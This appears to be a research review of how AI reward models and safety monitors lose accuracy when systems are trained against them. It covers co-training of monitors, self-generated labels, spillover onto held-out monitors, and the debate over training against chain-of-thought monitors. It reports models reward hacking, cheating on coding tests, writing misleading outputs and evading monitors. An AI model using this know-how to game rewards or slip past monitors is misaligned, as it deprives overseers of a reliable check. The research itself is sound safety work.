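The main obstacle for everyone else is the cost of labels. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the American minimum wage, compared with $25 of computing for the same Atari experiment. But each of those labels required only a glance at short video clips, and judging a long proof or a large software change takes far more time and skill. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes human feedback as expensive and reports that most existing RLHF implementations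 still collect it only once.

Fresh labels may be more informative, which would offset some of the cost of collecting them. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports that a method developed at Google DeepMind needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match ordinary training on 200,000 labels collected in advance. The method updates the reward model and the policy as labels arrive. It also estimates the reward model's uncertainty and uses this to choose informative comparisons, so the updates alone do not account for the tenfold saving. The researchers extrapolate that the saving would be a thousandfold with a million labels.

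A cheaper option is to let another model do the labelling. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) did this in *RLHF Workflow* because groups with limited resources usually can't afford repeated human feedback. They trained a preference model on public datasets and used it in place of people in every round. The labels are independent of the policy, but the labelling model is a frozen monitor. It can become less accurate as the policy changes, and each retrained reward model will learn its errors. Wolf and colleagues' experiment can't reveal this problem, because the gold model's preferences are correct by definition in that experiment.

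## Can the monitor be trained at the same time as the system?

Retraining between rounds still leaves the monitor frozen during each round. Co-training avoids this by updating the monitor every few steps, which is too often for people to label each new batch. The labels must instead come from an automatic source, such as an answer key, the monitor's own scores or a vote among the system's answers. Co-training with an answer key has worked well in mathematics. Co-training without one has also produced better monitors, but over short runs and mainly where the models were already right more than half the time.

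### Labels from an answer key

The simplest way to use an answer key is to have a program compare each response with it. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested one such program, Math-Verify, on VerifyBench, a benchmark of model responses whose correctness is known. Of the responses it accepted, 96% were correct (its precision), but it accepted only 63% of the correct ones (its recall), because it often fails to find the answer in a response with an unusual format. Its acceptances therefore make good labels, but its rejections make poor ones, since 204 of the 738 responses it rejected (28%) were correct.

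Hong and colleagues designed their training loop around this difference. Each step has two stages:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each problem. The monitor reads the problem, the reference answer and a response, and returns a score. The scores update the policy in the usual way.
2. The program picks one response that Math-Verify accepts. A language model rewrites it so that it ends in a wrong answer, and tries again until Math-Verify rejects the result. The monitor then trains to score the original above the rewrite.

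The second stage relies on Math-Verify's rejections to confirm that the rewrite is wrong, so a rewrite that kept the right answer but garbled its format would be mislabeled as an example of an error.

The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on 10,000 problems and tested it on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. When they froze the monitor, the reward jumped to nearly 1 at about step 120 and accuracy began to collapse. They describe a fall from 58% to below 52% in the text, but list the frozen run at 29.7% in the results table, compared with 54.6% before training. With co-training, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy ended at 58.05%. A Llama policy also collapsed against the frozen Qwen-based monitor, so using a monitor from another model family did not prevent the exploitation.

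The co-trained monitor added little to Math-Verify, the program that supplied its labels. With Math-Verify alone as the reward, the Qwen policy reached 57.55%, half a point less than with the co-trained monitor. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that a learned monitor is worth having when a program can check the answers, though it is strong evidence that this frozen monitor was exploitable. A learned monitor could add more in fields where a program recognises only a few of the correct answers. Hong and colleagues suggest using their method in such fields, but tested it only on mathematics.

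They also checked whether constant updates would destabilise the monitor. Its accuracy on VerifyBench stayed near 89.7% throughout, varying by less than half a point. This suggests that the monitor did not forget what it had learned, but it is weak evidence that the policy could not exploit it. The policy exploited the frozen monitor even though that monitor's accuracy on the same benchmark could not change. A better test would be to measure the monitor's accuracy on the policy's latest responses.

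*RL Tango* (2025) trains a monitor, called the verifier, that comments on every step of a solution, judges each step correct or incorrect, and then gives an overall verdict. The verifier earns a reward when its overall verdict agrees with an answer key, plus a bonus for following the required format, but it receives no labels for individual steps. The system updates three times for every update to the verifier, and its own reward combines the answer key with the verifier's judgments of its steps. In the main runs, the verifier's share of that reward starts at 10% and shrinks to 0.1%, to limit reward hacking.

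Even with true labels, a verifier can learn the wrong behavior if the labels are unbalanced. Early in training, most of the system's solutions were wrong, so the verifier soon learned to reject everything. Giving more weight to whichever kind of solution was rarer fixed this.

With this method, a 7-billion-parameter system averaged 46.1% on five competition benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for a system trained on the answer key alone. The verifier improved too. On ProcessBench, where annotations mark the faulty steps in solutions, it scored 43.9, compared with 42.1 for the best earlier verifier of similar size. (The score combines accuracy on faulty solutions with accuracy on correct ones.)

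The comparison with a frozen verifier comes from a much easier task, in which 1.5-billion-parameter models had to join the last letters of up to twelve words. The system trained with a frozen verifier made no progress for the first 20 steps and ended up less accurate than one trained with no verifier. Training both gave the best result. But the frozen verifier had learned little beyond the output format and was inaccurate from the start, so the test does not show how well a good frozen verifier would work as the system changes. A more informative test froze the system instead, and the verifier stopped improving early because it kept receiving the same kinds of solutions. Changes in the system can therefore help the monitor learn, provided the labels come from a source other than the system or the monitor.

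One of the paper's sample outputs shows how a shared error can persist despite such labels. The problem is to count the integers *n* for which an expression in log *n* is a real number, and the correct count is 901. The system answered 1,000 because it confused the range of log *n* with the range of *n*. The verifier correctly rejected the solution, but it made the same mistake and got 899. A reward based on the overall verdict gives the verifier full credit.

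### Labels from the policy's progress or the monitor's own scores

Many requests to language models have no reference answer. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* instead relies on the assumption that training makes the policy better. The policy first trains on pairs of its own responses, ranked by the reward model. The old and new versions of the policy then each respond to a fresh set of prompts, and the reward model trains to prefer the new version's response. The two models take turns, so this is close to periodic retraining, but no outside judge evaluates the responses.

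The assumption fails when the policy starts to overoptimise, because the method then labels responses that contain the latest trick as better. The researchers discard pairs in which the reward model scores the older response much higher, but a reward model that gives high scores to the trick won't score the older response much higher, so these mislabelled pairs stay in the data.

In one test, the researchers trained the policy four times in a row. Its win rate against a reference model, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 34.7% to 41.0% and then 44.9%, but fell to 40.3% for the fourth version. The reward model still scored the fourth version higher than the third on 57.7% of prompts. Labelling the fourth version's responses as better would probably have taught the reward model more errors than corrections. To guard against this, they stop once the reward model scores the new version higher on fewer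 than 60% of prompts. The rule worked here, but it depends on the monitor's own scores, which may be wrong.

The method did well within that limit. An 8-billion-parameter reward model improved from 84.7% to 87.0% on RewardBench. The policy's win rate reached 54.1%, compared with 47.2% for a policy trained on more data with a frozen reward model. Mistral, a model that had played no part in the reward model's training, reached a win rate of 46.8% with the updated reward model and 42.0% with the original. This is evidence against a private code like the one Anil and colleagues' cooperating networks developed, because a code shared only by the reward model and its policy would not have helped Mistral.

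Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, go further and use the reward model's own scores to label responses. They add a second output to the reward model that predicts, from the prompt alone, the average score the policy's responses will receive. At each step, the policy writes 16 responses. Those scoring clearly above the prediction are labeled good, and those clearly below it bad. The reward model is trained to push the two groups' scores further apart and to adjust its prediction to the new average. The policy then trains on the updated scores.

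Using a predicted average keeps the reward model from learning false differences between equally good answers. In one of the paper's examples, two correct answers, "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography", scored 7.47 and 7.72. Both counted as good because they were above the predicted average of 5.38. The group's actual average would have fallen between the two scores, and the reward model would have learned to score one synonym lower. When Wang and colleagues used actual averages, the reward model's mean accuracy on six benchmarks fell from 76.0% to about 69%, probably for this reason.

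With the predicted average, mean accuracy rose to 77.3%. More training on an existing set of comparisons gave 76.4%, and the full method with a frozen policy gave 76.5%, so updating the policy at the same time added less than one percentage point.

Wang and colleagues argue that a policy optimized for high scores finds the responses that the reward model scores wrongly, and that these then serve as the reward model's hardest training examples. But finding these errors does not correct them, because the method adds no information about which responses are actually good. An overrated response will usually score above the prediction, so the method labels it good and the update raises its score further. The method may help the reward model apply what it has already learned more consistently to new text, which would explain a small gain, but it cannot correct an error that is already well established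 in the reward model.

### Majority votes and the consensus trap

A vote among the system's own answers at least compares several attempts. But Pan and colleagues found that rewards from majority votes become less accurate as training makes the attempts more alike, a problem they call the "consensus trap". Once a wrong majority is nearly unanimous, the vote looks the same as it would for a correct answer. They tried discarding problems with small majorities, which improved the labels at first, but the advantage disappeared as majorities grew on every problem.

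One method trains a single model both to solve problems and to check solutions. The model writes 32 solutions to a problem, and the most common answer becomes the provisional label. The model then checks up to eight of the solutions that gave this answer, and the problem stays in the training data only if more than half of the checks accept them. As a solver, the model earns reward for matching the most common answer. As a verifier, it earns reward for accepting that answer and rejecting the rarest one. It also practises revising the solutions it rejected.

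Pan and colleagues train on equal numbers of majority and minority solutions. In a variant that lacked this balance and used a different training algorithm, the verifier ended up rejecting almost everything, as the verifier in *RL Tango* did early on.

The method outperformed training on plain majority votes only when the verifier was trained too. With the full method, a 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 69.0% of MATH500 on its first attempt, compared with 65.1% after training on majority votes. When the verifier was not trained, the model solved 64.6%.

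On MATH500, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy at checking its own solutions rose from 54.0% to 86.5%. The paper's headline result, a rise from around 55% to over 85%, describes this model, the best of three. The other two reached 81.2% and 77.2%. These figures measure accuracy against true answers that were not used in training.

Part of the rise comes from better solutions rather than better checking. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 50% of the problems on its first attempt before training and 77% afterwards. If the figures refer to these attempts, the accuracy of a verifier that accepted everything would also have risen from 50% to 77%. The actual verifier's lead over that baseline grew from about 4 points to 10, so checking did improve, but by less than the full rise. On AIME 2024, a harder contest, the same model solved 14.6% of the problems and judged 58.8% of its solutions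 correctly. Rejecting everything would have scored 85%. Even if the model misjudged every correct solution, it must have accepted at least 31% of the wrong ones.

### When self-generated labels fail

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) studies a more extreme failure, in which a model trained on its own majority votes ends up giving the same answer to every problem. Ding starts from a finding by He and colleagues that such training was stable with up to 128 problems but consistently led to reward hacking with 512 or more. This needs an explanation because more data usually makes training safer.

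Ding explains this as a race between two processes. Voting pushes the model towards its most common answer to each problem, right or wrong, and that answer barely changes once the model is confident. But because all problems share the network's parameters, they can all reinforce a change that moves every answer the same way, such as a preference for a particular number. With more problems, each receives a smaller share of the updates and takes longer to settle, while the shared preference can grow as fast as before. If the shared preference takes over first, the reward approaches its maximum and accuracy drops to the fraction of problems for which that one answer is correct.

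The simplest version has *N* yes-or-no problems and three votes on each. If the model gives its preferred answer with probability *p*, the average pull towards that answer is

*F* = *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1)

The pull is zero at *p* = 0.5, where the model has no preference, and at *p* = 1, where nothing is left to change. It peaks at about 0.096, when *p* is about 0.79. In Ding's simulations, half the problems initially favour each answer, and the model collapses when

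λ² · *N* · ln(0.096 / *F*) > 2.6

where λ is the strength with which the shared parameter affects each answer, and *F* takes its value at the start of training. Suppose λ is 0.2. If the model begins with *p* = 0.62, collapse requires about 130 problems. If it begins with *p* = 0.73, collapse requires about 1,130, and above 0.79 the simple model does not collapse with any number. Self-generated labels are therefore riskiest when the model is unsure of its answers, and a developer would most want a check on it then.

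Ding's evidence comes from theory, simulations and a small Transformer, not a large language model. In the Transformer, removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back, which supports the mechanism. However, the quantitative forecasts ranked runs by risk but underestimated collapse, and they were right no more often than always predicting collapse.

Ding also tried a bonus for varied answers, which gives the model no information about which answers are right. The bonus prevented the model from giving one answer everywhere, but the network then collapsed along a different shared direction and lost accuracy.

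In the consensus trap, the model can settle on a different wrong answer for each problem, whereas in Ding's collapse it comes to give the same answer to every problem. Pan and colleagues' filter addresses the consensus trap by having the model examine the reasoning, but they did not test whether the filter prevents collapse over long runs.

### Did the errors become more alike?

None of the five co-training studies measured the correlation between the monitor's errors and the system's. All five tested only the monitor's accuracy against outside labels. (Ding's experiments have no separate monitor.)

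| Study | Source of the monitor's labels | Test of the monitor | Were the training tasks checkable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Rule-based checker and rewritten answers | VerifyBench | Yes |
| *RL Tango* | Answer key | ProcessBench | Yes |
| *Mutual-Taught* | Newer policy's response assumed better | RewardBench | Mostly not |
| Wang and colleagues | Monitor's own scores | Six benchmarks | Mostly not |
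| Pan and colleagues | System's majority vote | True answers on four benchmarks | Yes, but training did not use the answers |

Pan and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of the correlation between the filter's errors and the solver's. If 30% of the solutions are wrong, the formula for P(both wrong) gives a correlation of about 0.75 early in training, when the filter caught 22% of wrong solutions, and 0.53 later, when it caught nearly half. The correlation fell even though the two roles share every parameter and had no outside labels, conditions under which it should have risen if joint training erodes independence. However, 0.53 is still high, and the estimate comes from one small model that trained on the problems only twice, so it does not rule out a later rise.

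### From mathematics to honesty and harm

Success in mathematics depended on an answer key, or on a majority answer that was usually right. Neither is available for judging honesty. A statement is dishonest if the model asserts it while believing it to be false, so even a complete list of facts would not show which statements are dishonest. A majority vote would be even less reliable, because a model that told the same lie every time would be judged honest. With harm, people disagree about what counts as harmful, and the damage may depend on what someone later does with the answer.

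The open-ended experiments suggest that the gains do not carry over automatically. In *Mutual-Taught*, the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions rose from 86.4% to 95.7%, but its accuracy on the safety questions fell from 87.8% to 85.1% after one update and returned to 87.8% after the second. *Mutual-Taught* suggests that the reward model learned most where the policy was already strong, because the new policy's responses were better examples there. If so, this kind of co-training will help least with judgments the system itself makes badly.

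Wang and colleagues also tested PRIME, an earlier co-training method designed for checkable answers, on general instructions. Training with PRIME lowered their 4-billion-parameter policy's win rate from 50.0% to 43.4%, while training with their own method instead raised it to 53.3%. They attribute the drop to the lack of clear right and wrong answers in such tasks. Language models judged all these comparisons, and Wang and colleagues say human studies would be stronger evidence, especially for safety-critical instructions.

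Part of Hong and colleagues' method could carry over. It needs some reliably good outputs and a way to make bad ones from them. A developer could have a language model insert a lie into an honest answer and would then know which version was dishonest. But such lies may look different from those a policy learns to tell under training, and the developer would still need a source of honest answers. A program can check some claims directly, such as whether a coding model ran the tests it says it ran. For these claims, the results from mathematics are a reasonable guide. For most judgments of honesty and harm, people would have to supply the labels, and the developer could correct the monitor only as fast as those labels arrived.

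## Does a monitor kept out of training stay reliable?

A developer with too few outside labels to keep correcting the monitor that trains a system can at least keep another monitor out of training and use it as a check. RohanS (2026), in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, proposes using some monitors to supply the reward and others only for evaluation. ("CoT" is short for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) Training does not reward the system for satisfying a held-out monitor, so a good score from that monitor should still be informative. But July 2026 experiments at Aether Research, an AI safety group, suggest that a held-out monitor can lose accuracy even though its scores never reach the system.

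### What a held-out monitor is worth

Matt MacDermott's *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (2025) illustrates the idea with made-up numbers. A developer has a list of training methods, 90% of which produce a misaligned model, one whose goals differ from those the developer intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a small change to a misaligned model's parameters is enough to make it pass.

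If the developer penalises failing the test during training, almost every model will pass, but MacDermott expects only about 10% to be aligned, the same share as before. If the developer instead tests each finished model, discards any that fails and tries another method, then out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones and 9 of the 90 misaligned ones would pass. A model that passes would therefore have a 50% chance of being aligned. The developer would have to train five or six models on average to find one that passes.

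A second held-out test of the same quality would raise the chance to 90% if the two tests' errors were independent, but would leave it at 50% if the tests always gave the same verdict.

MacDermott concedes that testing achieves little when aligned models are rare and the test is poor. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned. A commenter on the post adds that the training methods may all succeed or fail together. If none of them works, a developer who tries ten has a 65% chance of seeing at least one misaligned model pass.

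### How training can weaken a monitor it never uses

MacDermott's calculation assumes that the held-out test does not get worse. Feedback spillover breaks this assumption. It occurs when training on one monitor changes the system's behaviour in ways that weaken another. If two monitors respond to similar features of a text, a system that learns to lower its score on one may also lower its score on the other. This can happen even if the monitors' errors are independent at first, because both may fail on outputs that the system has not yet learned to produce.

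*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that policies trained with AI judges that reason before scoring learned to write misleading outputs. These outputs also earned high scores from the "gold-standard" judge used for evaluation and on Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark that relies on an AI judge. The gold-standard judge was a poor check from the start because the judges used in training had learned from its reasoning.

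A held-out monitor can also become less accurate when no monitor contributes to the reward. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) reports on models trained in three environments, with a monitor reading their chains of thought. The monitor's accuracy dropped sharply in two of the three when training rewarded only task success. Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward made its accuracy worse in all three. A developer therefore needs a control run in which no monitor affects the reward to tell spillover from ordinary drift.

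Developers can also use a held-out monitor in training by mistake. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, technical errors at Anthropic exposed some models' chains of thought to the oversight signal during training. One error went unnoticed for a long time and affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A developer who was unaware of the error and used the chains of thought as evidence would have overestimated how much they revealed.

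### The Aether experiments

The Aether researchers trained Qwen3-8B on short programming problems that it could pass by cheating. The reward depended on a visible test, so the model could write code that passed this test without solving the problem. When it stayed honest throughout training, its task score levelled off at about 60%, so it could earn more by cheating. To discourage this, the researchers subtracted a penalty:

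reward = *T* − λ*S*

Here *T* is 1 if the code passes the visible test and 0 otherwise, *S* is the monitor's suspicion on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ = 1, cheating code that passes the test earns 0 if the monitor's suspicion is 1, and 0.5 if it is 0.5. The researchers also tried λ = 0.5 and a penalty that grew from 0 to 1 during training.

The researchers used six monitors. Four were versions of two AI judges, the weaker Haiku 3 and the stronger DeepSeek-chat, both chosen to be good but not perfect at recognising cheating. One version of each judge read only the final output, and the other also read the reasoning. The remaining two monitors were probes, one trained on human-written honest and cheating solutions to the same problems and the other designed to detect deception more generally. In each run, one monitor supplied the penalty and the other five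 were held out, except in control runs, which had no penalty.

A probe reads activations, so training can weaken it by changing what the system writes or how it represents a text internally. The Aether researchers ruled out changes in representation by running the system's text through a frozen copy of the original Qwen3-8B and giving the probes that copy's activations. The same text then always got the same score, so any decline in a probe's performance had to come from changes in what the system wrote.

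Reading the text through a frozen copy makes the results easier to interpret but probably less complete. A probe attached to the trained system itself could also lose accuracy because training changes the system's representations, and the experiments can't show how much. Developers could use a frozen copy outside the laboratory too, but they would have to run another model, which would lose much of the compute a probe saves.

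### Measuring how well a monitor separates good from bad

Average suspicion of cheating code is not enough to judge a monitor, because its suspicion of honest code may have changed as well. The researchers therefore also measured the gap between the two:

*d′* = (mean score on bad outputs − mean score on good outputs) / standard deviation

The standard deviation describes how widely scores vary within each group. If the two groups have different standard deviations, the usual convention is to average their variances and take the square root. A *d′* of 0 means the groups' average scores are the same, and a *d′* of 2 means they are two standard deviations apart.

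A related measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad output scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The two measures are linked if the scores in each group follow a normal distribution:

AUROC = Φ(*d′*/√2)

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. Before training, Haiku 3 had an AUROC of about 0.9 and DeepSeek-chat about 0.99.

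In one run, the researchers trained the system against the version of Haiku that read both reasoning and output. The held-out DeepSeek judge that read the same material fell from a *d′* of 3.75 to 1.25, and its AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.810. This decline would matter a lot in use, though the fall in AUROC may look tolerable. If the scores for good and bad outputs are normally distributed with equal spread, and the developer sets the alarm so that 1% of good outputs trigger it, the monitor would catch 92% of bad outputs at the original *d′* but only 14% at the new one.

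This judge had come to rate honest code as more suspicious, because the system now surrounded honest and cheating code with similar text. Its suspicion ratings for cheating code had not fallen, so with its old alarm threshold it would still have caught much of the cheating, but with many more false alarms. The other monitors in this run did worse, and several ended with a *d′* of about 0. The weak judges now rated cheating code as harmless, and the probes rated almost everything as suspicious.

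### Which monitors weakened each other

That run was an extreme case. Most monitors lost a little separation even in the control runs, probably because the system's outputs drifted as it cheated more. The researchers subtracted this loss to estimate the effect of training against a particular monitor.

Training against the strong judge seemed to make most other monitors *better* at separating cheating from honest code. The system rarely fooled this judge, and discovered how to cheat only when the penalty was very low. The other monitors may have improved because the system gained little from disguising its cheating, so whatever cheating remained was easy to recognise.

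Training against the weak judge had worse effects. What the system learned from one version of Haiku transferred well to the other, and the probes also seemed to lose separation. Training against a probe weakened all the AI judges considerably, perhaps more than it weakened the other probe, although the estimates were very uncertain. The probes and AI judges depended on the same text in these experiments, so they may not be safe checks on each other even though they work very differently. The researchers say they could not have predicted whether training on one would help or harm the other.

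The researchers also compared changes in suspicion across runs. When the strong judge's suspicion of cheating code fell, the weak judge's fell by at least as much. When the weak judge's suspicion fell, the general deception probe's fell much less: in one illustration, by 0.011 compared with the judge's 0.1. But the strong judge's suspicion usually fell only from certainty to about 0.9, so it is a large extrapolation to conclude that a system able to fool it completely would fool all six monitors.

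These results come from a few dozen training runs of one starting model in one environment. The average changes include only runs in which the system cheated on more than 10% of problems at some point, so they describe what happens once cheating takes hold rather than how often it does. The researchers couldn't explain why some monitors declined less when the system trained against them than when they were held out. They also didn't measure whether a held-out monitor catches what the training monitor misses, which is the independence that raised the chance to 90% in MacDermott's example. The experiments are good evidence that spillover can happen, but weak evidence about which pairs of monitors it affects.

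### When recalibration is enough

A monitor whose scores have only shifted is much easier to repair than one that no longer separates good outputs from bad. Suppose honest outputs score 30 on average and cheating ones 70, each with a standard deviation of 10, and the alarm is set at 50. The means are 4 standard deviations apart (*d′* = 4). If the scores are normally distributed, the monitor catches about 98% of cheating and raises a false alarm on about 2% of honest outputs.

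Suppose training lowers both averages by 20. At the old threshold, the monitor catches only half of the cheating. Because *d′* is still 4, moving the alarm to 30 restores the original performance. If instead the average for cheating falls to 40 while the average for honest outputs stays at 30, *d′* falls to 1. With the alarm at 35, the monitor would miss about 31% of cheating and flag about 31% of honest outputs. Recalibration can only reduce one of these errors by increasing the other, so the developer has to retrain or replace the monitor.

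In the Aether experiments, changes in suspicion were more strongly linked across monitors than changes in *d′*. If that holds elsewhere, shifted scores will be the more common problem, and many held-out monitors will remain useful with a new threshold. The researchers were unsure how much weight to give this result.

Recalibration still requires outside labels. To set the false-alarm rate, a developer needs the monitor's scores for recent outputs known to be good. To learn how many bad outputs the monitor misses, the developer also needs recent bad outputs, including ones that no monitor flagged, which are the hardest to find.

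Retraining a held-out monitor does not by itself make it part of the system's training, because its scores still don't affect the reward. The danger is greater when the developer keeps retraining a monitor that supplies the reward. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda thinks that a developer who trains a system against one frozen probe could probably still train a new probe on the finished system and use that as the check. If the developer instead retrains the probe every 100 steps, the system may learn to avoid representations that any probe can read. Frequent retraining would probably make the probe a more effective source of reward, but could make a held-out monitor harder to build later.

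A commenter questioned whether refreshing a probe is riskier than using one in the first place, since a system that has changed its representations once in a way a new probe can still read may well do so again. Nanda replied that repeated refreshing puts far more pressure on the system to become unreadable to probes in general. He lists as an open question how training against a frozen probe affects later probes. The Aether experiments don't answer it, because their probes read a frozen copy.

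### How checking can become training

The Aether researchers found that held-out monitors usually weakened gradually, so a developer who checks several times during a run is more likely to notice the decline than one who checks only at the end. But a developer who changes the training after every bad result, and keeps the changes that improve the monitor's score, is optimising the system for that score, even though the monitor never contributes to the reward.

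If a developer trains ten versions of a system and keeps the one that scores highest on a held-out monitor, that score will exaggerate the version's quality, as in best-of-*N* sampling.

MacDermott accepts that developers can overfit to a validation score, which is used to compare finished models, but argues that in practice this is much less of a problem than training on the score directly. Choosing among ten versions of a system uses far less information from the monitor than making thousands of updates that each adjust the system's parameters to improve the score. The protection weakens as developers check the score and adjust the system more times.

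Beren Millidge, quoted by RohanS, suggests borrowing from the statistics of multiple comparisons and making the test stricter for a system that has gone through more rounds of adjustment. For example, if a developer plans to test ten versions and wants at most a 10% chance of passing any misaligned one, each test may pass no more than about 1% of misaligned models. Millidge also suggests keeping a set of tools out of training and abandoning the process if any of them raises an alarm. Stopping gives the system less to adapt to than repeated adjustment does, provided the developer doesn't keep restarting with small changes until none of the tools raises an alarm.

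### Should developers train against monitors at all?

Some researchers want to keep most or all monitors out of training. RohanS quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz would let developers train on a model's final output, but never on its reasoning or on tools that inspect how it reached that output. John Wentworth objects even to training against output monitors, because such training also rewards bad behaviour that looks good.

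*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* turns the worry into a calculation. A "schemer" here is a misaligned model that hides its aims. Before training against the monitor, let *a* be the probability that the model is aligned, *w* the probability that it is a schemer the monitor can detect, and *s* the probability that it is a schemer the monitor cannot detect. Training removes the detectable schemers. It may also change the ratio of aligned models to undetectable schemers, by a factor *R*. The probability of an undetectable schemer then becomes

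*s* / (*s* + *Ra*)

This is no higher than before only if

*R* ≥ 1 + *w*/*a*

Suppose 60% of models would be aligned, 30% detectable schemers and 10% undetectable ones. If training removes the detectable schemers and favours neither remaining group (*R* = 1), the share of aligned models rises to 86%, but the share of undetectable schemers also rises, to 14%. *R* has to reach 1.5 to keep undetectable schemers from rising above 10%. If 30% of models would be aligned and 60% detectable schemers, *R* would have to reach 3. Finding scheming in many separately trained versions of a model is therefore a reason for more caution about training against the monitor that detected it.

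The same arithmetic applies to discarding models that fail a test. In MacDermott's example, misaligned models that pass make up 9% of all models but half of those left after the failures are discarded. Discarding doesn't make the remaining misaligned models harder to detect, whereas training may teach detectable schemers to hide. Neither calculation provides the most important quantity, *R*. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* suggests estimating it by training on some monitors and evaluating with others, but according to a reply, developers don't yet have enough uncorrelated monitors. Spillover makes *R* even harder to estimate, because a held-out monitor that had lost accuracy would flag too few schemers, and the estimate would be too high.

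The reply recommends keeping monitors as far from training as possible by default, because training against a monitor ruins it as a measuring instrument and developers have an incentive to declare success once the most obvious sign of trouble has disappeared. The counterargument is that some failures are frequent and individually not very harmful. Leaving them in the model still does some harm, so training on examples that a monitor has found can be reasonable.

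RohanS goes further and favours training on several strong and varied monitors, with some held out. Part of the evidence is an experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to insert hidden flaws into code. Reasoning helped the model succeed against one monitor, but not against two at once, one reading the code and the other also reading the reasoning. In experiments by the research group FAR, models trained with a lie detector that caught fewer than about 70% of lies lied more than 85% of the time, while those trained with a detector that caught more than about 80% lied less than 25% of the time. Strong KL penalties had a similar benefit. These results fit Aether's finding that the stronger judge was hard to evade, though they don't show what would happen with systems more capable than their monitors.

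The effect may also depend on what the monitor rewards. Kaufmann and colleagues, cited by RohanS, found that rewarding a particular kind of reasoning made a model harder to monitor when that reward conflicted with the reward for the model's output. Penalizing reasoning about cheating creates this conflict if cheating still earns the task reward. Rewarding clear writing usually doesn't create it, so it may be safer.

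RohanS thinks that with enough variety it may even be acceptable to train on every monitor. Several commenters disagreed, because a developer would use a held-out monitor to find out whether the training had worked. Daniel Kokotajlo wanted at least one test, and preferably several, that developers never train on, or on anything similar. He considers the chain of thought the best candidate.

Nanda argues that researchers should study training with model internals before anyone rules it out. All training rewards an imperfect measure of good behaviour, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow scores based on outputs but forbid those based on internals. He adds that probes and similar tools haven't yet been shown to work as final tests, and that training may break one kind while leaving others intact. Bronson Schoen replied that developers tend to adopt a useful technique unless someone has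 already shown that it damages monitoring, which wrongly puts the burden of proof on those who suspect damage.

*when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a response to MacDermott, also rejects a single rule for all monitors. Ordinary training objectives already correlate somewhat with alignment, so no check is wholly separate from training. The response proposes deciding for each measure whether it is more useful in training or held in reserve, given how much of the ability to measure alignment the developer would lose and what retraining would cost.

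The choice could also change over time. *Should you train against the monitor?* argues that it depends on how much safety comes from models being aligned and how much from people being able to detect misalignment. Its author expects developers to rely more on alignment as AI systems take over more decisions, and would then slowly begin training against the monitor. If a developer could deploy only one model, the author tentatively gives about a 35% chance that it should be one trained against the monitor. The developer would still need evidence that the models were aligned before giving up detection, and a held-out monitor is one of the few ways to get it.

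## How can a developer decide when to retrain, and test the new monitor?

Any monitor can become less accurate as the system it oversees changes, even if it never supplies a reward. A developer therefore needs to detect the decline and check that a new version is better. Measuring accuracy on an old benchmark isn't enough for either, because the benchmark's outputs did not come from the latest system.

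### What developers say they do

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a report by the Qwen Team at Alibaba, concludes that no fixed reward function can stay effective as a policy becomes more capable, so developers must keep rebuilding their checks as they train. Part of its evidence comes from coding agents that fix bugs in real software projects and earn a reward if their fixes pass the project's tests.

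An agent can also pass by cheating, for example by finding the published fix online. The team had already blocked several ways to cheat, for instance by deleting later changes from each project's history. It then reviewed attempts by one of its models, Qwen-Turbo, which passed the tests 60% of the time overall. Attempts that tampered with the evaluation scripts passed only 41% of the time, so this kind of cheating no longer helped. But the 4% of attempts that retrieved a published solution passed 72% of the time, and reinforcement learning would tend to make such attempts more common.

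The team therefore added a behaviour monitor, which compares each attempt's commands, network access and edits with a list of suspicious patterns and cuts the reward if it finds a match. After each interval of training, an AI reviewer reads attempts by the latest policy, mainly ones that passed the tests or set off the monitor. Recurring new tricks go on the list. Updating the list serves the same purpose as periodic retraining, although the updates described don't change a network's parameters.

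Averaged over three benchmarks, 28.57% of attempts passed by cheating after training without the behaviour monitor, compared with 0.56% after training with it. The share that passed without cheating was 40.22% after training without the monitor and 60.53% after training with it. The report's introduction also credits a quality judge, which screens out tasks with unclear instructions or unsuitable tests, but the detailed comparison only tests the effect of adding the behaviour monitor. It doesn't test whether an updated monitor works better than a frozen one.

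The behaviour monitor also decided which attempts counted as cheating, so these figures count any cheating it missed as honest. The overall pass rate, including cheating, was 61.1% with the monitor and 68.8% without it. The lower pass rate with the monitor suggests the policy did not simply replace the known tricks with equally effective hidden ones, but some hidden cheating could remain.

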